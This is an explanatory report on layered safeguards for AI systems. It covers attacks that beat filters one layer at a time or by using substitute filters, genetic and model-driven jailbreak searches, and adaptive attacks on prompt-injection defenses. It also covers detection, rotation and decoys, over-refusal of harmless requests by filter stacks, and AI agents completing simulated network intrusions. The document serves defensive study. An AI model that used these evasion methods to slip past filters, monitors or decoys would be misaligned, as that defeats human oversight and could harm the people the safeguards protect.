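For a third test, the researchers prepared the attack on substitute filters, which they built from a different model with much simpler instructions. They had full access to the substitutes, including the scores. This attack succeeded on 33 percent of requests and cost about $30 in computing time. The test was meant to represent an attacker who learns only whether the real stack as a whole blocked a request. To save time, however, the researchers chose among their candidate attacks by trying them on the real filters individually. Such an attacker could only test combinations on the whole stack, so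 33 percent may be somewhat high for the same effort.

The attack prepared on substitutes also depended on the output filter reading the complete answer before judging it. McKenzie and colleagues expect the attack to fail against a filter that checks an answer while the model is still writing it. But the attack would send the real system only about 40 attempts per request, far fewer than the staged attack needs, so the system's operator would be less likely to notice.

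### Seven kinds of safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a more varied stack. Its seven layers were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as strings of random characters
- a token-anomaly statistic, which looks for unusual text without using a model
- two activation classifiers, which read the protected model's internal states for signs of a harmful request, one early in the model's processing and one midway through
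- a guard model, which is a separate language model that judges requests and answers against a safety policy
- a refusal-priming prompt, which adds instructions that encourage the protected model to refuse harmful requests
- a perturbation aggregator, which makes several copies of a request, changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed these layers around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 that is fairly easy to manipulate, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. They chose a weak model because they could not measure how often layers fail together if the layers hardly ever failed.

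Their main attack was a genetic search, which imitates evolution. It started with a population of candidate prompts, kept the best, and recombined and altered them at random over 30 generations. These changes were blind in much the same way as mutations, but the search took account of the layer it was attacking at every stage and began with prompts that already worked on the unprotected model. Blocked candidates could also stay in the population and contribute to later ones, an advantage that bacteria lack.

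With no safeguards, the genetic search succeeded on 74 percent of requests. Five of the seven layers made no measurable difference when used alone, with success rates between 72 and 75 percent. The perturbation aggregator alone lowered the rate to 65 percent, and the guard model alone lowered it to 3 percent.

The weak layers did stop some attacks. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from an older method that adds the same odd-looking string to every request, but none of 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search. The midway activation classifier caught 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording and none after the search had reworded them. A defender who had tested only the older attacks would have greatly overestimated both layers.

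### What it means for layers to fail together

Researchers can mean three different things when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each layer, when free to adapt to each one separately?
- Do two layers let through the same prompt?
- How often does an attack get past the assembled stack?

Suppose one wording of a request gets past the likelihood filter and another gets past the guard model. Each layer might still block the wording that defeats the other. The full stack's behavior may not match these separate results, because the attacker can search for a third wording that defeats both layers, and because some layers change what later layers receive.

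Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three. For the overlap between two layers they used a correlation, φ, which is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, the share that gets past both would be 1 percent when the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0, 5.5 percent when φ is 0.5, and 10 percent when φ is 1.

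When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the layers separately, the correlation (φ) between layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs that didn't include the guard model. They also ran the same attack three times on Vicuna without safeguards, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of layers exceeded this by more than 0.03, which is less than the variation between the unprotected runs. Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others, with or without safeguards. This difference in difficulty accounted for 71 or 83 percent of the correlation between layers, depending on the method of calculation. The layers didn't fail independently, but this may have little to do with shared weaknesses in how they work.

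To test whether layers fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 finished prompts from their searches through every layer. The likelihood filter and the early activation classifier let all 800 through, so the model's outcomes behind the two layers were identical (φ = 1) and matched those of the unprotected model. Calling these layers perfectly correlated would be accurate but misleading, since neither did anything against this attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such tests so that researchers can distinguish a shared weakness from a layer that isn't working.

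A layer that works differently from the others helps only if it also catches some of the attacks that the stack faces. The token-anomaly statistic should have been the most independent layer, because it uses no model, but it blocked only seven of the 800 prompts. Yang found a much larger benefit from a dissimilar layer when nobody was trying to evade it. When a referral to a human reviewer counted as a miss, adding written rules to groups of three AI judges stopped 86 actions that the judges had missed, compared with 22 for adding a fourth judge. Both totals cover four groups, so some actions count more than once.

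### What got past the assembled stack

A defender who has tested each layer separately can predict how the stack will perform by counting the requests on which the attack defeated every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with direct attacks on the assembled stacks, using the genetic search:

| Stack | Measured success | Predicted success | Success against best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
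| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both activation classifiers | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Midway classifier and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The attack succeeded less often against the six weaker layers combined than against the best of them alone, but none of the four pairs improved on its stronger layer. In all five stacks without the guard model, the attack succeeded more often than expected from the separate tests.

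Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between layers, but luck in the search could explain much of it. Each run against the unprotected model succeeded on about 74 percent of requests, and the correlation between runs was 0.62. By the formula for φ, two such runs would both succeed on about 67 percent of requests. Someone who mistook them for tests of two different layers would predict a 67 percent success rate against the pair, even though a single run with no layers achieves 74 percent. Two of the four pairs in the table have this same prediction. Counting only the requests on which every separate attack succeeded means that a request counts as protected even if an attack failed on it through bad luck.

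The product rule is even less accurate here. Multiplying the success rates against the six weaker layers gives 14 percent, far below the measured 57 percent. Each rate already counts requests that Vicuna itself refused or failed to answer usefully as failed attacks, so multiplying the rates counts the model's own resistance six times. The rule requires the share of attacks that each layer alone misses, but these rates measure the layer and the model together.

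Adding the six weaker layers to the guard model made no measurable difference to security. The attack succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts against the full stack and 9 of 300 against the guard alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The additional layers made the system much less useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent it 100 harmless requests on similar subjects. Vicuna refused 8 of them with no safeguards, 26 with the guard model and 83 with all seven layers. Those 83 included 23 that no layer had refused when used alone. The layers must have affected one another, because nobody was searching for harmless prompts that the system would refuse, so luck in the search can't explain the result. The full stack also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests, chosen because models often refuse them by mistake.

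The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2, another small model from 2023, which refuses much more readily. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but it did so by refusing everything, including all 500 harmless requests. Without the guard model, the other six layers let through 6 percent of attacks. The predicted rate was 1 percent, and the refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5 percent.

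The results on Llama 2 also show how much a measured success rate depends on the search for attack prompts. The attack aimed at the unprotected model succeeded on 15 percent of requests. Prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed had developed against the perturbation aggregator succeeded on 42 percent when tried on the unprotected model, so the 15 percent figure had understated how vulnerable the model was.

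### An attacker that rewrites its own attempts

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a second attacker, a language model that reads the protected model's reply and rewrites its prompt in response. This is closer to a planning adversary because it can use the reply to a failed attempt, not only the fact that the attempt failed. It had a median of only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

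| Safeguard | Genetic search | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early activation classifier | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Midway activation classifier | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The attacker model did worse than the genetic search against the unprotected model and six of the seven layers, most likely because it had a smaller budget. But against the seventh layer, the guard model, it succeeded more than six times as often with a thirtieth of the attempts. The genetic search could only recombine sentences from a fixed stock, and the guard model flagged the results as attempts at manipulation. The attacker model could rewrite the request itself until the guard model classified it as harmless.

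Against this attacker, 81 percent of attempts fail with the guard model in place, and 78 percent fail with no safeguard at all. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the first figure to point out that the guard is not useless, but most of those failures probably have little to do with it. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate searches, but the guard model appears to have gone from stopping nearly everything to stopping very little.

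The refusal-priming prompt showed the opposite pattern. It made no difference to the genetic search but reduced the attacker model's success from 22 to 7 percent. A defender who could use only one layer would therefore choose the guard model after testing with the genetic search, but the refusal-priming prompt after testing with the attacker model. Using both layers might protect against both attackers, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of pairing. The results for the assembled stacks come from the genetic search, so they don't show whether the pairing would work.

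The guard model's results don't isolate the effect of planning, because the genetic search and the planning attacker also differed in other ways. Both knew about the defenses and could test candidates before settling on one, but the genetic search was limited to a fixed stock of sentences, which may have held it back more than its lack of planning did. A fairer comparison would let both attackers write freely and give them the same number of attempts.

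Both protected models were old and small by the standards of 2026, and the tests covered single requests but not long conversations. The automated grader also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked 618 responses, most of which the grader had found hard to judge, and counted 494 successful attacks where the grader had counted 402. An error of that size is too small to explain the difference between 3 and 74 percent, but it makes the small differences between the weaker layers uncertain.

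A more basic limitation is that φ becomes unreliable when a layer blocks almost everything. On Llama 2, three estimates of how consistently the guard model failed on the same requests were about 0, 0 and 0.7. The method therefore works less well on strong safeguards, which are the ones defenders most need to know about. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this as an open problem.

### Twelve defenses attacked one at a time

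*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about individual layers. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

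Two of the defenses help a model stay on the user's task by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's instructions. Existing attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but the adapted attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who together succeeded on every test in a selected group. An automated search succeeded on 69 percent of those tests.

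One defense, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. If it does, the instructions probably came from the material the model was reading. An attack that didn't take MELON into account succeeded 76 percent of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95 percent, so keeping the method secret would have helped only a little.

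Nasr and colleagues tested each defense on its own, so these results are only indirect evidence about stacks. Attackers who can defeat each of two defenses 95 percent of the time might still struggle to find one prompt that defeats both. The tests also varied from one defense to another, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defense, not how much work it would take.

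Nasr and colleagues' tests of filters come closer to testing a stack, because a successful attack had to get past the filter and also make the model behave badly. The attacks' success rate exceeded 90 percent against three of the four filters and reached 71 percent against the fourth. In these tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which outsiders often can't. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks also worked when they combined several safeguards, but the main text gives no success rates for the combinations.

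The study shows that defenders shouldn't multiply published miss rates together without checking how the developers measured them. If an adaptive attacker gets past each of four layers 95 percent of the time, the four together miss 81 percent of attacks, even if their failures are independent.

### Safeguards on commercial models

Companies can use larger filters than most academic researchers can, train them on private data and watch for suspicious accounts. Their safeguards have become harder to beat in at least some areas. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts tested both for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across a range of harmful requests. Finding one for biological misuse took them 40 times as long on the more resistant model.

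If attackers can beat layers one at a time, adding a second layer as strong as the first should only double their work. A 40-fold increase suggests that at least one layer became much stronger, or that the attackers could no longer work on the layers separately. The comparison can't show which, because developers often improve a model's training and its filters at the same time.

AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report draws on two years of testing and came out in December 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026. AISI also saw the improvement only for certain models and types of request, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that protection still varies between companies.

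Anthropic's researchers tested an early version of its layered filters, called constitutional classifiers, with thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. McKenzie and colleagues consider this a reasonable guide to how the filters would perform against attackers of low or medium skill, but warn that a time-limited exercise could greatly overestimate their protection against more sophisticated attacks.

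McKenzie and colleagues also tried their layer-by-layer approach on two commercial systems from 2025. A single method got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to give harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all 100 when a language model could rephrase the questions. They also got OpenAI's GPT-5 to answer such questions, even at its longest reasoning setting. A further OpenAI layer, which reviewed conversations afterward, flagged the exchange and made the system block later harmful answers sooner, but only after the first answer had reached the user. Both companies agreed that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

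These attacks took more human skill than the ones on the experimental stack. Automated search alone failed against Claude Opus 4's input filter because the filter blocked every attempt, so the search had no partial success to build on, as with Valiant's parity functions. The search became useful only after people found a method by hand that worked some of the time. It also sent so many harmful requests that Anthropic would have banned the researchers' account if the company hadn't approved the tests in advance.

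## Detecting probes and replacing defenses

An attacker who beats the layers one at a time has to fail many times. Each failed attempt is a probe that gives the attacker information about a defense but also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. A defender who notices in time can shut the attacker out and repair the damage. Defenders can also replace the layers often enough that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date, even if they never notice a probe.

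### The chance of finishing unnoticed

Lohn adds detection to the model of a learning attacker, who needs n(1 − p)/p failed attempts on average to beat n layers. If each failure goes unnoticed with probability u, then

chance of finishing unnoticed ≈ u^(n(1 − p)/p)

In Lohn's example there are 15 layers, each attempt has a 5 percent chance of beating a layer, and the defender notices 5 percent of failed attempts. An attacker fails 285 times on average before beating all 15 layers, and the chance that the defender notices none of 285 failures is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2.2 million. If 100,000 separate attackers try, the chance that at least one gets through undetected is about 4.4 percent, which matches Lohn's figure of less than 5 percent.

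That figure is too optimistic, because 285 is only an average. Some lucky attackers need far fewer failures, and they are the ones most likely to escape notice. An exact calculation has to follow the attacker from one attempt to the next. Each attempt can beat the layer (5 percent), fail and alert the defender (4.75 percent), or fail without alerting anyone (90.25 percent), in which case the attacker simply tries again. The chance of beating a layer before alerting the defender is therefore

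p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − u)) = 0.05 ÷ 0.0975 ≈ 0.513

The attacker has to succeed 15 times in a row, with nearly even odds each time, which happens in about one in 22,400 campaigns. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99 percent. Reducing that chance to below 5 percent takes 22 layers.

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after this correction, since modest improvements in a defense can offset a very large number of attackers. With 15 layers, raising the detection rate from 5 to 10 percent lowers the chance of a breach from 99 percent to about 1 percent.

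### What the model takes for granted

The model gives every attacker the same chance of being discovered, but Lohn notes that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Suppose one attacker in 100 is so careful that the defender notices only 1 percent of its failures. Each of these attackers has about a 2 percent chance of getting past all 22 layers, so about 22 of the 1,000 careful attackers would succeed.

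Lohn also assumes that once the defender discovers an attacker, the defender can tell from the logs which layers it broke and repairs them all, for example by resetting passwords and patching software. With these repairs, an attacker that came back after each discovery would need about 2.4 million campaigns to get past 22 layers. If the defender repaired nothing, the attacker could resume where it left off and would get through after being caught about 21 times.

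Attackers in the model don't tell one another what they have learned. Lohn reasons that defenders might listen in and fix the broken layers, but copies of one AI system might be able to share findings privately. A repair made because of one attacker can also stop others who had found the same weakness, a benefit to the defender that the model leaves out.

Finally, the model counts only attempts on the real defense. If an attacker can prepare reliable methods against 20 of the 22 layers offline, it risks discovery only at the remaining two and gets past both about one time in four.

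### Replacing every layer

Instead of waiting to detect an attack, a defender can replace all the layers on a schedule. The attacker then has to beat every layer before the next replacement or start again. With five layers and a 5 percent chance per attempt, it needs at least five successes in the m attempts it can make between replacements:

chance of a breach = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(m, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ᵐ⁻ᵏ

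Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the m attempts succeed.

| Attempts between replacements | Chance of a breach before the next replacement | Chance of a breach within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | 12% |
| 50 | 10% | 89% |
| 100 | 56% | Over 99.9% |

In 100 attempts, an attacker averages the five successes it needs to beat all five layers, but in 20 attempts it averages only one, so a breach takes unusual luck. Replacing the layers after every 20 attempts instead of every 100 therefore makes a breach before the next replacement about 220 times less likely.

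The schedule for replacing defenses has to depend on the number of attempts rather than elapsed time, because a monthly replacement might allow a human attacker 20 attempts and an automated one 20,000. Replacement therefore works best with a limit on how fast anyone can make attempts.

The calculation also assumes that nothing the attacker has learned works on the new layers. A repaired layer may block the exact attack the defender saw but still have the weakness that made it possible. Suppose each of the attacker's five old methods has a 50 percent chance of working on the replacement for the layer it beat. If the attacker tries those methods first and uses its other 15 attempts on the layers that remain, its chance of a breach within 20 attempts rises from 0.3 to 18 percent.

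Fifty percent is a plausible assumption, since the AI judges Yang tested shared about half their misses. A new judge may therefore be a poor replacement for an old one, even if it comes from another company. A replacement that works differently, such as written rules, is less likely to have the same weakness.

Defenders also do better when they add new layers together. Suppose an attacker has beaten the whole defense and the defender has five new layers ready. If the defender adds each one only after the attacker has beaten the last, the attacker needs about 100 attempts to beat all five and breaches the defense five times. If the defender adds all five at once and the attacker can see which layer refused each attempt, it still needs about 100 attempts but gets in only at the end. If it can't see which layer refused, it has to beat all five in the same attempt, which takes about 3.2 million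 tries.

### Hidden refusals and limits on attempts

The main evidence that hiding refusals protects AI safeguards comes from McKenzie and colleagues. Their attack succeeded 71 percent of the time when they watched which layer refused, and 33 percent when they prepared it on substitute filters instead. The second attack also used about a thirtieth as much computing time, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of hiding alone. A third of the requests still got through, so hiding refusals doesn't stop an attacker with a good enough substitute.

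McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the protected model write every refusal, even when a filter made the decision, so that all refusals look alike. To make attackers' substitute filters less useful, they recommend training the real filters on private data or building them from a model that isn't public.

A limit on attempts can serve the same purpose as frequent replacement. An attacker who gets only 20 attempts against five layers has a 0.3 percent chance of success. But the limit has to apply to the attacker, not just to each account. Someone with 50 accounts has 1,000 attempts and can use what they learn from one account on the next, so they will almost certainly get through. Lohn points out that defenders can also slow an attack by locking accounts, throttling data transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

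Limiting the number of attempts does little against an attacker whose first guesses are good. In the guard-model tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a limit of 24 attempts per request would have stopped the genetic search early but barely affected the more successful attacker, the language model that rewrote its own prompts.

### Randomized and moving defenses

Moving target defense keeps changing a system's configuration so that an attack prepared for one version fails on the next. In software diversification, for example, the defender runs many variants of the same program with different memory layouts. According to *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), each change effectively resets what the attacker knows.

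Random choice can also make the product rule useful again. Suppose each of five layers has ten versions, the defender picks one version of each layer at random for every request, and the attacker can beat one version of each. On average, one attempt in 100,000 then gets past all five layers. With only one layer, the attacker would need about ten attempts, so the defender would also have to limit attempts.

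This works only if an attack that beats one version tends to fail on the others. That condition failed for Alotaibi and Ahmed's perturbation aggregator, which follows the majority of the model's responses to randomly altered copies of a request. On Llama 2, it blocked every prompt from the older kind of attack its inventors designed it to stop. But the genetic search could look for prompts that worked on average across the random changes. Of 100 prompts it found this way, 42 succeeded without the aggregator and 53 with it.

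That increase could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the randomness helped. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that changing the characters may disrupt a model's tendency to refuse, so most of the copies get an answer. On Vicuna, however, the aggregator lowered the success rate of the prompts aimed at it from 74 to 60 percent.

A defender who always chooses the configuration that looks best can also become predictable. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) studies attackers who feed false data into a system's measurements and learn from how the system looks after each change. The researchers generated five candidate changes at a time and compared always using the highest-scoring one with choosing randomly among the feasible ones. They found that generating candidates this way could reduce recurring patterns in the defense, leaving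 attackers less to reuse.

Moving defenses are rare in practice. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that the changes often have to happen within seconds, too fast for people to make them, and that few engineers have the necessary expertise. It suggests that AI agents could make the method practical by generating the variants and scheduling the changes.

The performance lost in reconfiguring would still limit how often a system can change. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) models the problem as a game in which neither side sees everything and the defender has to find a rate of change that balances this loss against the risk of attack.

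According to *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), reconfiguring a system makes the defender's own map of it out of date along with the attacker's. In the paper's analysis, a defender who knew the schedule could contain a changing system with far fewer resources than a static one, but only with an exact clock. A defender who kept relying on old snapshots was worse off than before.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake asset, such as a computer or password, that no honest user has reason to touch. An alert from a decoy is therefore much stronger evidence of an attack than a failed login, which may be a typing mistake. In Lohn's model, decoys raise the detection rate without raising the number of false alarms.

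The best evidence on how well decoys work against human attackers comes from an experiment with more than 130 professional red teamers, which *The Tularosa Study* describes as the largest of its kind. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the results for 123 of them. Each spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real computers. For about half the participants, the network also had 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but that nobody could break into. The researchers warned some participants in each group that there might be deception on the network.

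| Group | Average number of successful exploits reported |
|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.3 |
| Decoys, warning | 1.9 |

Thirteen participants without decoys left evidence of having stolen valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

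The warning didn't help the attackers avoid the decoys. Warned participants set off their first alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, and aimed more attacks at decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

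These results probably overstate how quickly decoys would expose a careful attacker. Half the machines were decoys, and a single packet sent to any of them set off an alert, so a routine scan of the network was enough to trigger one. Participants had only a day and faced no consequences for being caught. No one was watching the alerts, so the experiment doesn't show how often a defender would have stopped the attack.

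AI attackers have given more mixed results. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, set up a small service that protected a collection of records. In two exploratory sessions, an AI agent ignored every decoy because it found a real access key that the service had leaked. Ghifiardi then removed the leak and ran 60 sessions with another model:

| Defense | Agent obtained the records | Defense cut the agent off |
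|---|---|---|
| Real key still leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the measurable protection of the records came from removing the leak. The fake key added detection, because the agent found it where the real one had been and tried to use it. Ghifiardi concludes that a decoy should be placed where the attacker can't avoid it. The test used one target and a small model, and 20 sessions without a theft can't rule out an attack success rate as high as 16 percent.

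A more capable attacker may be able to recognize decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested AI attackers against widely used decoy software. Attackers without special instructions identified 19 percent of the decoys, while those that knew the published signs of such software identified 97 percent and rarely mistook the real service for a decoy. The two groups saw nearly the same evidence but differed in whether they knew how to interpret it.

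The human red teamers had learned only that deception was possible, whereas these AI attackers learned how to recognize it. Decoys can therefore work against an attacker that knows they exist, but may not work against one that knows what they look like. Operators need to change the decoys' appearance regularly, just as they need to replace the layers, and many neglect to do so. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey in which 27 percent of the decoys had not been updated for 31 months.

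*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which AI agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognized. It also proposes sending every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the system, where the attacker may keep working without learning it has been caught. But if the copy is too accurate, the attacker could use it to rehearse attacks on the real system.

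### The cost to honest users

Every layer that can stop an attack can also refuse a harmless request. If 22 independent layers each wrongly refuse 1 percent of harmless requests, together they refuse about 20 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each layer could refuse only about one in 2,200. Independence makes an attack less likely to get past every layer, but it also increases the total number of false refusals, because layers that work differently tend to refuse different harmless requests.

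Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, more than the 60 expected from testing each layer separately. The researchers had set the thresholds of several layers to block 1 percent of ordinary instructions, but one of these layers, an activation classifier, blocked 26 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A rate measured on everyday traffic can therefore badly underestimate how often a nurse asking about overdoses or a student asking about malware will be refused.

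How often a defense causes refusals of safe prompts also depends on the model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that rule-based checks were the most likely to refuse safe prompts, and that one defense could make a Gemma model refuse more than half the prompts in a test set. Refusal rates for other defenses varied so much between models and test sets that a developer couldn't predict them from the defense alone.

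More layers also make faults harder to find. Of those 83 refusals, 23 occurred only when Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers worked together, so an engineer checking the layers one by one would have found no reason for them. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defenses for an AI agent's memory, and one of them could no longer reach the stored data. It failed on every question until the researchers fixed it. They noticed because the program crashed, and they warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. A defender who introduces several layers at once should therefore test the complete combination privately first.

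Automatic responses to an alert can also shut out the wrong party. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it had found, and the system cut it off. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in the study.

Hidden refusals make such mistakes harder to correct. A user who sees only a standard refusal can't tell whether to reword the request, contact support or give up. The company can privately log which layer blocked the request and have a person review appeals. But attackers can appeal too, and they learn which layer stopped them if the reviewer explains the decision.

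## AI agents against many-step defenses, alone and in groups

How long a layered defense lasts depends on how often the attacker beats each layer, how fast it makes attempts, and what it learns from the failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies this by giving AI agents simulated company networks to attack. The agents improved quickly during 2026, although the networks had no active defenders.

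### A 32-step attack

One of the simulations, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, which include finding machines, exploiting their flaws and stealing passwords. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

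Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their scores would differ by three or more over a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

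Suppose that the model gets one try at each step, that every step is equally hard, and that success at one step has no effect on the others. The product rule then gives

chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing one step)³²

An overall success rate of 30 percent implies a success rate of 96.3 percent per step, and 60 percent implies 98.4 percent. A gain of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the success rate of the whole attack, but to achieve it the model must cut its failure rate per step by more than half, from 3.7 to 1.6 percent.

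Requiring more steps also helps the defender less against the better model. Doubling the number of such steps from 32 to 64 would cut the first model's success rate from 30 to 9 percent and the second's from 60 to 36 percent.

### Retries and difficult steps

The 96.3 percent figure depends on how one counts the steps, so it does not measure how well Mythos Preview performs a step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. The same calculation with milestones instead of steps gives success rates of 87 and 94 percent.

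The models can also try a step more than once. AISI let each attempt at the network use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so an agent had room to fail at a step, change its approach and try again. If a single try succeeds with probability r and the agent has time for t tries, its chance of getting past the step is

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

An agent that succeeds on 15.2 percent of its tries will get past 96.3 percent of steps if it has 20 tries at each. Giving it 25 tries raises its success rate on the whole attack from 30 to about 59 percent, although it is no better at any single try. A more skillful model and a more persistent one can therefore get nearly the same score. AISI found that the models kept making progress as they used more tokens, up to the limit, so persistence probably accounts for part of their success.

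The steps also differ in difficulty. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. If a model can do 31 steps reliably and succeeds at the remaining step 30 percent of the time, it completes 30 percent of its attacks. A defender would gain much more from making that step harder than from adding several easy ones.

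None of these tries carried any risk, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and AISI doesn't penalize a model for setting off alerts. If defenders shut an agent out as soon as they noticed a failed try, the agent that succeeds on 15.2 percent of its tries and gets 20 tries per step would be much less likely to complete the attack. Its chance would fall from 30 percent to about 7 percent if they noticed 1 percent of failures, and to about one in 4,000 if they noticed 5 percent.

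Those figures are based on the assumption that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A planning adversary would probably take more care if failures could end the attack. AISI's agents had no reason to be careful, so their results don't show how often agents trying to avoid alerts would set them off.

### A hardened network

AISI has since built harder simulations. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. Its defenses include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that watches for attacks on individual machines. The designers of The Last Ones put flaws in the network for the agent to find, but Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to its target, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve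 Zero Energy* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research area in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost completed The Last Ones, failed every time. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

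A defender who had tested this network against GPT-5.6 Sol would have correctly measured a miss rate of zero for that model, but could not have used that rate to predict how the network would hold up against the next generation.

The agents also behaved like planning adversaries. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defenses, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI hadn't seen this kind of behavior in its earlier simulations.

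The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of the Windows security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup mistake also in effect removed a layer of defense, by letting the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI system responding to alerts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the design, said the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But it also said the simulated network may be more secure than those of many real organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps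 likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

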